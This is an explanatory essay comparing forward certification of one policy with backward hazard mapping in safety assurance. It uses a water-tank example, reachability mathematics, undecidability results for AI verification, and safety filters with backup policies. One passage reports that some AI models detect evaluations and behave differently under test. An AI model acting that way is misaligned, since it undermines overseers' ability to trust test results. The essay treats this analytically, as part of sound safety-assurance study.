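# Certifying one safe plan or mapping every route to catastrophe: two strategies of safety assurance

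## Two ways to argue that a system is safe

Safety assurance is the work of showing whoever must approve a system that it will not cause unacceptable harm. The system may be a chemical plant, an autopilot, a walking robot or an AI model, and the approval may concern its training, release or daily operation. One approach is forward certification, in which the analyst follows the behaviour the designers intend from the permitted starting conditions and proves that it never leads to the harm. The other is hazard mapping, in which the analyst starts with the harm and works backwards step by step to find every state and route that leads to it.

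The two strategies can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A proof that the intended behaviour is safe covers only that behaviour, but a valve may stick, an operator may misread a gauge, or a trained controller may pick an action that nobody foresaw. The main dispute between the strategies is whether such a proof is enough when the system may behave in other ways.

### A tank, a plan and a policy

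One example is a tank that overflows when the water reaches level 6. Each minute, a controller adds or removes one unit of water. In the same minute, a surge in the supply that the controller cannot predict may also add one unit.

A state is a description of everything the analysis represents about the system and its surroundings at one moment. The tank's state is a single number, the water level. Most systems need more than one number, and more than a location, to describe their state. Kuwajerwala and Chen (2020), in a tutorial for newcomers, use the example of a Rubik's cube, whose states are its arrangements of colours, and one can ask which arrangements are one, two or three turns away from a given one. An unsafe state is one that counts as the harm, which for the tank is a water level of 6 or higher.

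A plan is a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose the tank starts at level 2 and the plan is "fill, drain, fill, drain". Without surges, the level goes to 3, 2, 3 and 2, which is safe. With a surge every minute, it goes to 4, stays at 4, and overflows in the third minute, because the third action is "fill" regardless of the level. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, so it can respond to changes in level caused by surges. The policy for this tank is "fill below 3, otherwise drain".

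| Level now | After "fill" (no surge / surge) | After "drain" (no surge / surge) | Action under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 2 | fill |
| 3 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 | drain |
| 4 | 5 / overflow | 3 / 4 | drain |
| 5 | overflow / overflow | 4 / 5 | drain |

Forward certification from level 2 now requires checking only three levels. Filling at 2 leads to 3 or 4, draining at 3 leads to 2 or 3, and draining at 4 leads to 3 or 4. None of these actions leads to a new level, so the reachable set (all the states the system can get to from its starting states) is 2, 3 and 4. The policy is safe because this set does not include level 6.

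Those six cases (three levels, each with and without a surge) determine whether the system is safe under every possible sequence of surges, however long. Simulation could not do that. Mitchell points out in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that analysts typically run individual simulations to disprove safety, since one bad run is enough, while a proof needs a guarantee that they have covered every possible run.

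The set of levels 2, 3 and 4, together with the six checks, is a certificate, meaning a proof or other checkable object showing that a stated safety claim holds in a stated model. Anyone who distrusts the analyst can redo the checks. If a system has infinitely many states, nobody can list every case, so the certificate takes another form. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes certificate functions, which are formulas that assign each state a number. In one common kind, the system's permitted moves can never take the number across the threshold that separates the starting states from the harmful ones. Such functions are often hard to find. The alternative is to compute the reachable set, but doing so precisely takes a lot of computation, so analysts usually settle for an over-approximation, a computed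 set that is certain to contain the true one.

In the tank example, suppose a crude method can establish only that the level stays between 1 and 5. That range is wider than necessary, but it excludes 6, so the proof still holds. A cruder method that gives a range of 0 to 6 proves nothing, though the tank is just as safe as before. *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) explains that if the over-approximation touches the unsafe region, the system may enter that region and safety is not guaranteed, so tight over-approximations are better than loose ones. A failed proof of this kind is therefore weak evidence of danger, because the calculation may just have been too coarse.

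All of this holds in the world model, the description of how actions change the world, which can be wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) state in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it. If surges can bring two units of water instead of one, the level can rise from 2 to 5 in the first minute and overflow in the second, even though the controller follows its certified policy throughout.

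### Searching backward from the overflow

Now we work backward from level 6. One minute earlier, the water could have been at 5 with the controller filling, or at 4 with the controller filling and a surge arriving. Going back another minute adds levels 2 and 3, and a third minute adds 0 and 1, because the water rises two units in each minute that has both filling and a surge.

The most important entry is "fill at level 4". The certified policy routinely takes the tank to level 4, where a single wrong action can overflow it at once if there is a surge. The forward proof is correct, but it doesn't cover this case because the controller never fills at level 4 under the policy. An operator who had read only the proof would therefore not know that one mistake during normal operation could lead to an overflow. Separate methods address how many mistakes a certified policy can tolerate.

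This discovery came from letting the search consider actions outside the policy, not from working backward. An analyst who works back from level 6 and permits only the policy's own actions finds no route to an overflow, because no level from 0 to 5 leads to one under the policy. A forward search that lets the controller do anything does find the overflow. Mitchell proves that the two directions give the same verdict when both assume the worst about the same set of inputs. The strategies differ in practice because people working forward tend to take the intended behaviour as given, while people working backward tend to consider anything the system could physically do.

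Even that is only a tendency. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) describes a procedure for controllers that learn by trial and error. It first computes every state that one policy can reach from a given set of starting states, which gives a verdict of safe or unsafe. It runs the backward computation only if the verdict is unsafe, and again only for that policy. On the tank example, it would correctly find the policy safe and stop after the forward step, without finding the wrong "fill" at level 4.

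### Three claims that people confuse

"The tank is safe" can mean at least three things.

1. *This policy is safe.* From the permitted starting states, the system under this policy never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the surges do.
2. *Some safe policy exists.* There is at least one policy, perhaps not the installed one, of which the same is true.
3. *No available behaviour leads to harm.* The same is true of every policy, including foolish and hostile ones.

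Logically, the claims differ only in whether they concern a given policy, at least one policy or every policy. If no available behaviour leads to harm, then any given policy is safe, and if a given policy is safe, then a safe policy exists, but neither inference holds in reverse.

The tank example shows how these claims differ. The policy "fill below 3, otherwise drain" is safe. With "fill below 5, otherwise drain" instead, the tank can overflow from level 4, so the installed policy is unsafe, though a safe one still exists. If the surges bring two units, no safe policy exists, because the water gains a unit in every surge minute even if the controller only drains. The claim that no available behaviour leads to harm was false from the start, since four fills in a row from level 2 overflow the tank without any surge. Making it true would require rebuilding the tank, for example with a valve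 that shuts off all inflow, including surges, at level 4 and above. Water at level 3 could then rise to 5 at most, whatever the controller did.

An approver should want to know whether the claim is that some safe policy exists or that the installed policy is safe. Knowing that a safe policy exists helps a designer, who can look for it, but is nearly worthless to someone approving the policy already installed. Even a proof that the installed policy is safe is easily mistaken for a proof that the system is safe, which in ordinary speech suggests that nothing the system can do will cause harm. Hobbs and colleagues guard against this mistake by defining safety as a property of a system together with its controller, so that the term has no meaning without a controller. That is a sound rule for reading a certificate, but if the controller may go wrong, the approver also needs to know what harm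 the system could then cause, which the certificate doesn't cover.

### Two meanings of "dangerous state"

The word "dangerous" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can describe a state from which harm can no longer be avoided, or one from which harm is merely possible.

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, an example from Hobbs and colleagues, has not crashed yet, but no action by the driver will prevent the crash. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, build the same idea into a toy spaceship that hovers at one of five levels, under gravity that grows stronger near the ground. Level 5 is the crash. From levels 1, 2 and 3 the ship can stay up indefinitely if it uses its thrusters correctly. At level 4 it has not crashed, and it cannot avoid crashing. Levels 1 to 3 form the viability kernel, which is all the states from which some policy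 can still avoid harm for ever. (Where random disturbances have no upper limit, "for ever" is too much to ask. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead for a policy that avoids failure for a set number of steps with high probability.)

Eisele and colleagues note that some researchers use "safe" for every state that is not yet a failure, while others use it only for states from which failure can still be avoided. A robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet hit the floor is safe only under the first definition.

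Safety engineers commonly use the wider meaning, in which harm only has to be possible. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E, quoted in SEBoK's *System Safety*, defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to" an accident. Taken literally, this covers far too much. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a widely used method of hazard analysis, gives the example of "aircraft in flight", a state that could arguably lead to a loss but that nobody wants to prevent. The handbook defines a hazard more narrowly, as a state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions and that the system never needs to be in.

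For the tank, the two meanings give very different maps. Overflow can be avoided from every level below 6, because draining at 5 leads to 4 or 5 and the controller can keep draining. A map of the levels where overflow is unavoidable therefore contains only the overflow itself. But overflow is possible from every level, so a map of the levels where it is possible contains the whole tank. Both maps are correct, but an operator would learn little from either. It would help more to know which actions at which levels can lead to overflow, and how soon.

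The technical term is ambiguous too. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, observe that "backward reachable set" can mean the states from which the system cannot avoid entering a target or the states from which a controller can steer it there. They use the first meaning for harms, such as obstacles, and the second for goals. Using the first for harms is natural as long as the controller can be trusted to steer away from them. If the controller may fail or choose badly, the map should also include the states from which it could steer into the harm.

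### Kinds of evidence

People who approve real systems rarely have a table with four rows. They may have a mathematical or computer-checked proof about one policy in one model, accident records that show how systems have caused harm, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For AI systems, they may also have results from red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which the system fails, and from capability evaluations, which test what a system can do when pushed to its best performance. These sources can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake, because they support different claims. A proof about a policy can be valid even though a red team breaks the system by a route that the world model left out, and a red team can also miss such a route. Tests of AI models are further weakened because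 some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. Good behaviour under test may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour afterwards.

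## The mathematics of searching forward from a plan and backward from harm

Searching forward from the start and backward from the harm give the same answer to some safety questions and different answers to others. Mitchell identified in 2007 which questions belong to each group. In that paper, a safety problem consists of a model of how the system moves, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. The model also has an input, which is anything that can vary while the system runs, such as a controller's commands or a gust of wind. Whether the search direction matters depends on whether safety must hold for every input or only for some input that a controller could choose.

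### When the direction makes no difference

If safety must hold for every input, the system must stay outside the unsafe set for every starting state, every input and every time up to some limit. Safety fails if there exist a starting state, an input and a time that together put the system inside that set. A forward search picks a starting state and looks for an unsafe end state, while a backward search picks an unsafe end state and looks for a starting state that leads to it. The failure condition only requires that these states exist, so the order of picking them doesn't matter, and both searches find the same failures.

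Mitchell distinguishes the reach set, the states a system can occupy at a given moment, from the reach tube, the states it can occupy at some time up to that moment. When safety must hold for every input, an analyst can search forward or backward, using either the tube or the reach sets for every moment.

A fixed policy is a case of this kind, because it settles the controller's actions and leaves only the disturbances to vary. The policy has to be safe against all of them. Someone certifying a single policy can therefore search in whichever direction takes less computation.

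### When only the backward tube answers correctly

A designer who has not yet chosen a policy wants to know whether a safe one exists. The claim is now that for every starting state there exists an input that keeps the system outside the unsafe set at all times. The order of "for every" and "there exists" matters. For example, everyone having a mother does not mean that one person is everyone's mother.

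The claim fails if there is a starting state from which every input leads, at some time, to the unsafe set. Mitchell defines a backward reach tube that contains exactly the states with this property. The test is therefore exact, because a starting state has a safe input if and only if it lies outside the tube. The safe input may differ from one starting state to another.

The forward version of the tube contains a state if, for every input, the system reaches that state from some start, which may differ between inputs. The tube therefore shows whether a single input could keep the system away from one particular point from every start. The designer needs to know whether each start has some input that avoids the whole unsafe set, and Mitchell proves that the forward tube gives no information about this. It can touch the unsafe set when the system is safe and miss it when the system is unsafe.

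In Mitchell's example, a point moves right at speed 1 while a controller sets its vertical speed anywhere between −1 and 1. The unsafe target is a rectangle centred on the horizontal axis, with its front edge at 5 and back edge at 7. From (2, 0), the point takes three seconds to draw level with the front edge, and in that time it can climb at most 3 units. It can therefore clear a target of half-height 2, but it will hit one of half-height 4 whatever the controller does.

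The backward tube consists of the target and a triangle attached to its front edge. A point (x, y) to the left of that edge cannot escape a target of half-height h if |y| + (5 − x) is at most h. The tip of the triangle is therefore at x = 3 for the smaller target and x = 1 for the larger one, so (2, 0) lies outside the first triangle and inside the second. The forward tube also ends in a triangle, but that triangle extends from the starting region and does not depend on the target's size. Mitchell uses starting regions that run from 0 to 2 horizontally, with half-heights of 2 and 4.

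| Half-height of starting region | Half-height of target | Can every start avoid the target? | Backward tube | Forward tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Tip at 3, misses the starts | Tip at 4, misses the target |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | Tip at 3, misses the starts | Tip at 6, overlaps the target (wrong) |
| 2 | 4 | No | Tip at 1, overlaps the starts | Tip at 4, misses the target (wrong) |
| 4 | 4 | No | Tip at 1, overlaps the starts | Tip at 6, overlaps the target |

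The forward tube is right in two cases out of four, which is no better than a coin.

Even in the backward direction, the analyst has to use the tube and not a series of reach sets. For example, suppose a train without brakes is 10 units from a damaged stretch of track 1 unit long, and its driver can choose any speed between 1 and 2. For any given moment, the driver can choose a speed that puts the train either short of the damage or past it. An analyst who checked the moments one at a time would therefore never find one at which the train had to be on the damaged track, even though the train has to cross it at some time. This method fails because it sets the time before the driver chooses a speed, while the time of the accident depends on that speed.

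When a controller and a disturbance both act, the analyst must also decide which moves first. Wetzlinger and Althoff have the controller commit to an action at the start of each time step and let the disturbance vary freely during the step. This order is cautious because the disturbance can be the worst one for that action, so the set of states from which harm is unavoidable can't be smaller than if the disturbance moved first.

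Mitchell also shows that if a system's motion can run in reverse, a forward algorithm applied to the reversed system computes the backward tube. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* that when the forward tube's boundary is smooth, a controller can keep the system inside the tube forever despite disturbances. A designer could build a safe region this way, provided it contains no unsafe states. The guarantee can fail if the boundary isn't smooth. In Mitchell's example the forward tube ends in a sharp tip, and a point that always moves right cannot stay in a region that stops at 4.

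### The viability kernel and its complement

With no time limit, the backward tube contains every state from which failure is unavoidable, including the failure states themselves. Choi and colleagues state that all the remaining states form the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

For Mitchell's smaller target, the kernel is the whole plane except the rectangle and its triangular nose. At (4, 0), the point is 1 unit away from the target, but it can climb only 1 unit before reaching it and would need to climb more than 2 to avoid it.

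This example also shows why it isn't enough to forbid actions that would enter the unsafe set at the next step. A controller could fly straight ahead from (2, 0) without breaking that rule until every available action led to a collision. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point in general terms. To be safe indefinitely, the controller has to stay inside the kernel, so someone must first compute the kernel, or at least a usable part of it.

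### Proving safety with an invariant

To prove a system safe, it is enough to find an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every permitted starting state, contains no unsafe state, and has no step leading out of it. The system starts in this set and each step keeps it there, so by induction it never reaches an unsafe state. The proof doesn't require an exact map of either the reachable states or the doomed ones.

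Mitchell's point, starting at (2, 0), never enters the smaller target if it follows the policy "always climb at full speed". The proof uses the set of states whose height minus horizontal position is at least −2. The start is in this set, since 0 − 2 = −2. Under the policy both coordinates grow at speed 1, so their difference never changes and the point cannot leave the set. Every state in the target has height at most 2 and horizontal position at least 5, so the difference there is at most −3 and no unsafe state is in the set.

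The set in this proof is half of the plane. The states that the policy reaches form a single diagonal line inside it, and the states from which climbing leads to a collision form a band in the other half. Any threshold from −2 down to just above −3 would also have worked. In general, an invariant has to contain every state the policy can reach and exclude every state from which the policy leads to harm, but within those limits the analyst can choose a set that is easy to describe. With the larger target, the difference can be as high as −1 inside the target, so some states the policy can reach also lead to harm, and no invariant exists.

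An invariant's safety guarantee depends on which steps it is closed under. If it is closed under the steps of one policy, that policy is safe. If each state in it has at least one action that keeps the system inside, it is a control invariant set, and some safe policy exists. If it is closed under every available action, nothing the controller does can cause the harm. The half-plane meets only the first two conditions, because a controller that flies level from (2, 0) leaves the half-plane at once and hits the target three seconds later.

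Systems that move continuously have no separate steps to check, so Choi and colleagues use Nagumo's theorem. If the set has a smooth boundary, it is enough to check that at each boundary point some available motion does not point out of the set. At the edge of the half-plane, only climbing at full speed passes this check. A controller that acted only at the edge would have to change course abruptly, so engineers often use a control barrier function to measure how far inside the set the system is, and limit how fast that margin may shrink. Under a common version of the limit, the point in Mitchell's example could descend at full speed at a margin of 2, but would have to fly level or climb at 1 and climb at full speed at 0.

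The half-plane was easy to find because the system has two variables and simple motion. Choi and colleagues explain that barrier functions for realistic systems are harder to find because, at every point of the set, some action has to satisfy the limit.

### The price of a map

If no one can find an invariant by hand, a computer can try to calculate the backward tube. The classical method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, assigns each state a value equal to the system's smallest clearance from the unsafe set along its path, given the best steering and the worst disturbance. The disturbance can force a failure from any state whose value is zero or less. In Mitchell's example, the value at (2, 0) is about 0.7 for the smaller target, because the best path passes the target's corner at that distance.

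The computer works out these values on a grid, and both memory and running time grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *ConDR*. With 100 points along each axis, a system with three variables needs a million grid points and one with six needs a trillion. A finer grid also takes much longer to compute. For a chase between two players with four variables, Wetzlinger and Althoff measured 2.4 seconds with 15 points per axis and 197 seconds with 35.

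Even when a grid fits in memory, an ordinary solver may label unsafe states as safe, because it becomes exact only as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) make this point in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*. Their method computes a lower and an upper bound for each grid cell and leaves the cell unclassified if the bounds don't settle whether it is safe. It classified between 88 and 97.7 per cent of the space on systems with two to four variables. On a five-variable model of a bicycle, it had classified 11.5 per cent when it ran out of memory on a laptop with 18 gigabytes. A bigger computer would help, but each additional variable multiplies the work.

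Linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes, are far easier. Wetzlinger and Althoff avoid the grid by moving geometric shapes through time, so computing time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. For a platoon of trucks with 2,001 state variables, they computed in 84 seconds an outer approximation of the states that could not avoid the target at one moment. The tube, which covers a whole time interval, was much harder to compute, taking 70 seconds with 99 variables and exceeding the 100-second limit with 150. The tube determines whether a safe input exists, so 99 is the more relevant number here.

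For larger nonlinear systems, researchers train neural networks to estimate the values. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* on test problems with up to 80 variables, and their method also kept a small physical race car from colliding. But these estimates do not prove that a state is safe. Givens and colleagues explain that the usual training penalises errors in both directions equally, so a network may well label a doomed state safe. They train theirs to err towards "unsafe" by a chosen margin, and on four systems with up to 13 variables it mislabelled fewer unsafe states than the rival methods. They prove that the unsafe set given by the exact solution of the equation they train towards contains every doomed state. However, a trained network only approximates that solution, and checking its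 error at a finite number of points gives only a probabilistic bound.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) describes a way to close this gap. After training, a solver for logical formulas searches the whole continuous region for any point where the network's error exceeds a set limit. If it finds one, training resumes. If it proves that none exists, the network yields maps proven to contain the true set or proven to lie inside it. The search takes a lot of computation, which offsets some of the computation the network saved.

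Backward calculation also amplifies errors in contracting systems, where nearby paths draw together over time, and more memory doesn't fix this. If the distance between two paths halves at every step, an error of 0.001 shrinks to about a millionth after ten steps forward but grows to slightly more than 1 after ten steps backward. Mitchell studied this problem in a toggle, an electronic circuit whose output switches at half the rate of its input. Earlier work had verified the circuit by forward search, but Mitchell estimated that errors in a backward search could grow by a factor of e^1000 or more over a very short simulation. So the systems that are easiest to follow forward, because small disturbances die out quickly, are often the hardest to trace back from harm. Running a forward algorithm on the reversed system doesn't help, because the set being computed is itself sensitive to errors,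 whichever algorithm is used.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

Memory and rounding errors limit what people can compute in practice, but Rice's theorem (1953) sets a limit that better computers cannot remove. It applies to any property of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. Never producing a harmful output is one such property.

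*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) sketches why no verifier can examine any AI program and always answer correctly whether all its outputs are acceptable. If such a verifier existed, an adversary could write a program that runs it on the program's own code. The program would then produce an unacceptable output if the verdict was "acceptable", and only acceptable outputs if the verdict was "unacceptable", so the verifier would be wrong in both cases.

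Rice's theorem concerns procedures that must work for every program. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, or to decide the question for a restricted class of programs. A checker can also be right whenever it answers "safe", as long as it may sometimes answer "don't know". The theorem doesn't affect the half-plane proof above. Fox (2024) goes further in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that the theorem cannot in general settle whether it is possible to decide that an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. Even if Fox's argument is wrong, the theorem is a poor reason to give up on proofs about particular systems.

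Melo and colleagues therefore propose building AI systems only from a finite stock of components proved to have the desired property and operations proved to preserve it, rather than trying to verify an arbitrary system. This yields infinitely many systems, all of which have the property by construction. They also observe that an ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size. One could in principle test it on every input, but an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so this is infeasible for anything as large as a photograph.

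Their more practical proposal is a filter. A program called a judge labels each of the network's outputs acceptable or not, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless one, so the filtered system always satisfies the judge. Melo and colleagues concede that writing the judge is the hard part, and that halting makes safety decidable but doesn't show that a given system is safe.

The proposal also assumes that the judge would accept at least one output for every input. This means assuming that the system is always inside the viability kernel, never in a state from which harm is unavoidable. The assumption is plausible for a chatbot that can always decline to answer, but not for a vehicle. At (4, 0) in Mitchell's example, no command is acceptable, so the filter has nothing harmless to substitute. A judge for such a system would have to reject commands that lead out of the kernel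 while harm could still be avoided, so the filter would need the computationally demanding map after all.

Loops cause a further difficulty, which Melo and colleagues discuss. An agent that calls a language model repeatedly may never halt, even if the model halts after each answer. In that case, there may never be a final output for the judge to inspect. They propose building in a counter or a similar mechanism that forces the whole agent into a final state after a manageable number of steps. This restores decidability but rules out agents that run indefinitely.

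Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the remedy covers only one fixed system at one moment. If the system can rewrite itself, the certificate applies to the old version, and someone must still determine whether the rewriting preserves safety. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the property "is still safe after the next modification" to prove that no algorithm can decide this in general, and concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have lasting certificates.

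The proof rules out only a general method for arbitrary self-modifying systems, just as Rice's theorem does for arbitrary programs. In both cases, a designer can avoid the limit by building a more restricted system. Here, the system could adopt a modification only when it comes with a checked proof that the new version is safe and will apply the same rule to its successors. Safety would then be preserved through every modification. Gumbau Mezquita counts such proof requirements as a sacrifice, since the system would have to reject some safe changes that lack a proof, and so would be less than fully general. That is true, but many people would gladly accept the sacrifice. The objection is much stronger against a developer who certifies a model once and then allows it to change without any such rule.

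### Whether the model fits the world

As with the tank, all these proofs hold only for the model. If the point in Mitchell's example really moves right at speed 2, it has climbed only 1.5 units when it reaches the front edge, and it hits the smaller target.

An analyst can calculate how large an error a proof will tolerate. Here, climbing at full speed still clears the target as long as the true horizontal speed is below 1.5. Givens and colleagues prove a more general result. If a map meets its safety condition everywhere with a given margin, and the true and modelled motions differ by no more than that margin in the quantity that drives the calculation, the map still contains every state that is doomed in the real system. A larger margin tolerates a larger error but makes the map less accurate, so the controller has to avoid more safe states.

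No theorem gives the size of the actual error. Someone has to measure the speed and have grounds for thinking it will stay below 1.5 in conditions where nobody has measured it. A margin also covers only errors in what the model includes. If the analyst left out a second obstacle, no bound on the speed will reveal it, so someone has to look for obstacles missing from the model.

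## What a proof about one policy says when the system departs from it

The tank's certified policy, "fill below 3, otherwise drain", regularly takes the water to level 4, where one wrong "fill" during a surge overflows the tank.

Changing one number removes this weakness. Under "fill below 2, otherwise drain", draining at level 2 leads to 1 or 2, filling at 1 leads to 2 or 3, and draining at 3 leads to 2 or 3. The reachable levels are 1, 2 and 3, so this policy has a certificate of the same kind as the first.

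The two policies behave differently after a deviation, which is any action that differs from what the certified policy prescribes, whether by fault, chance or the system's own choice. Under the second policy, the worst single deviation is a "fill" at level 3 during a surge, which raises the water to 5. The controller then drains. Draining takes the water from 5 to 4 or 5, and from 4 to 3 or 4, so the tank never overflows, regardless of surges. A wrong "drain" only lowers the water. The second policy therefore tolerates any single wrong action, but it keeps about one unit less water in the tank. An approver who read only the two certificates could not tell which policy has this property.

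### How likely a harmful deviation is

Suppose the controller deviates independently at each step with probability e. It follows the policy at all T steps with probability (1 − e)^T, so it deviates at least once with probability 1 − (1 − e)^T. With e = 0.0001 and T = 10,000, about a week of one-minute steps, that probability is about 63%, so a controller that follows its certified policy 99.99% of the time will probably leave it within a week. Under the first policy, the chance of an overflow is somewhat lower than 63%, because the wrong "fill" has to coincide with level 4 and a surge.

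Under the second policy, the tank overflows only if the controller wrongly fills it twice, the second time before the water has drained back to its usual range. After the first wrong fill, the level is at most 5, and two minutes without a surge bring it down to 3. If every ten-minute stretch contains at least two surge-free minutes, the second wrong fill must come within ten steps of the first. At most 10T pairs of steps are that close together, and the controller deviates at both steps of a given pair with probability e². The chance of an overflow is therefore at most 10Te², or about 0.1%.

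That figure depends on how fast the tank recovers. If surges could arrive every minute, the water might stay at 5 indefinitely, and a second wrong "fill" at any later time would overflow it. The chance of two or more deviations in the week is about 26%.

The result depends even more on errors being independent. Suppose a sticking relay makes every wrong "fill" last two minutes, while the average stays at one wrong minute in 10,000. A two-minute fault then starts at any given step with probability 0.00005, and the chance of at least one in a week is about 39%. This makes a second deviation soon after the first almost 400 times as likely as it would be with independent errors.

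### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In learned controllers, one mistake often makes the next more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, study controllers that learn by copying an expert. The training examples come from states that the expert visits, so a wrong action can take the controller to a state where it has no examples to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

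*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the resulting bound as J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε. J(π) is the expected total cost of the learned policy over T steps, J(π*) is the expert's, and no step costs more than 1. ε is the rate at which the learner makes mistakes in the states that the expert visits. The bound contains T² because the learner may make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with probability about ε at each, and in the worst case every remaining step then goes wrong too.

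Over 100 steps with ε = 0.0001, the bound allows an expected extra cost of 1, compared with 0.01 if mistakes stayed isolated. Over 10,000 steps it allows an extra cost of 10,000, which is failure at every step, so it guarantees nothing. Mistakes really can compound, so the growth is not just an artefact of a loose proof. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input. One mistake makes all later outputs wrong until another mistake corrects them. For an error rate of 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 2,840 wrong outputs.

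Recovery again makes a large difference. If the learner errs at rate ε in the states it visits itself, and each error adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. If the expert can get back to normal within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but u can be as large as the number of steps left if a mistake causes permanent harm.

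To lower the error rate in those states, Ross and colleagues let the learner act, have the expert label the states it reaches with the right actions, and train the next version on all the examples so far. The learner thus practices recovering from its own mistakes, but on a real machine this means letting it make them first. The bound also still concerns average cost, and a policy with a low average cost can have a small chance of disaster.

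### Proving safety against a set of deviations

One repair is to add deviations to the model as disturbances, alongside the surges, and prove the policy safe against all of them. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, call a guarantee robust if the system never fails under any sequence of disturbances from a stated set. A probabilistic guarantee allows a small probability of failure even when every modelling assumption is true. They consider this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but warn that in driving, the statistics may miss rare, extreme events that determine whether the car is safe.

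For the tank, a robust proof against one wrong "fill" takes four steps.

1. Add a second number to the state, which records whether the wrong "fill" has happened yet.
2. Let an imaginary opponent choose the surges and the minute of the wrong "fill".
3. Work out every level the water can reach. Under the second policy these are 1 to 3 before the wrong "fill" and 1 to 5 after it.
4. Check that 6 is not among them.

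The same calculation for the first policy fails at step 4, because the opponent can wait for level 4.

This method requires engineers to specify the set of possible disturbances in advance. When they can't, a program may be able to estimate the set during operation. *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* describes such a program for a small uncrewed boat subject to wind, currents and motor failures. Ten times a second, the program estimates the disturbance from recent measurements and computes a region that should contain all the boat's possible future states. The proof that the region is large enough assumes that the estimate is accurate and that the disturbance changes no faster than a stated rate. A sudden motor failure may violate both assumptions until the estimate is accurate again.

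The proof also assumes that the disturbance stays within a chosen number of standard deviations. If that number is three, a normally distributed disturbance exceeds the limit about once in 370 samples, although exceeding it once may not push the boat out of the computed region.

### Measuring how much deviation a policy tolerates

An analyst can also look for the largest set of deviations under which a policy stays safe, by enlarging the set until the proof fails and then searching for an actual route to harm. For the second tank policy, the proof succeeds with one wrong "fill" and a search finds an overflow with two, so the policy tolerates exactly one. In larger systems, a coarse over-approximation may make the proof fail while the policy is still safe. The analyst then knows only that the tolerance lies between the largest set proved safe and the smallest set known to allow an accident.

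An approver needs to know how many wrong fills each policy tolerates. Neither certificate contains this number, but hazard mapping supplies it. In the earlier backward search from the overflow, the number of minutes it took to get back to a level is also the number of fills that can overflow the tank from there. The first policy visits level 4, which is one minute back, so it tolerates no wrong fills. The second goes no higher than level 3, which is two minutes back, so it tolerates one. No policy that starts at level 2 can tolerate two wrong fills, because two fills during surges raise the water from 2 to 6. A designer who wants a higher tolerance has to change the starting level or the tank.

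A single number is often not enough to describe what a policy tolerates. The second policy tolerates one wrong "fill" or one surge of two units, which takes the water no higher than 4, but not both together. A wrong "fill" at level 3 during a two-unit surge overflows the tank immediately. A statement of tolerance therefore has to specify which deviations may occur together, how large they may be and how much time must pass between them.

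Hsu and colleagues compare such assumptions to the car industry's "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is designed to work. An approver can usefully read a tolerance the same way. The proof covers every deviation in the stated set, and someone else has to show that the real deviations will stay inside it.

### Keeping a backup policy within reach

Tolerating one departure from the policy helps little if the controller may depart from it repeatedly. The third repair adds a safety filter and a backup policy, which is simpler and has its own proof of safety. The filter is a program between the controller and the machinery that checks each proposed action and replaces it if the backup policy might not be able to keep the system safe afterwards.

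For the tank, the backup can be "always drain", which keeps the water at 5 or below if it starts there. The filter allows "fill" at level 3 or lower, since the worst result is 5, and substitutes "drain" at levels 4 and 5. The water then never rises above 5. The proof assumes nothing about the controller's policy, so this holds even if the controller requests "fill" every minute forever.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such methods. In each, the nominal policy performs the system's task, and the backup policy brings the system to a set of states where it can keep the system safe indefinitely.

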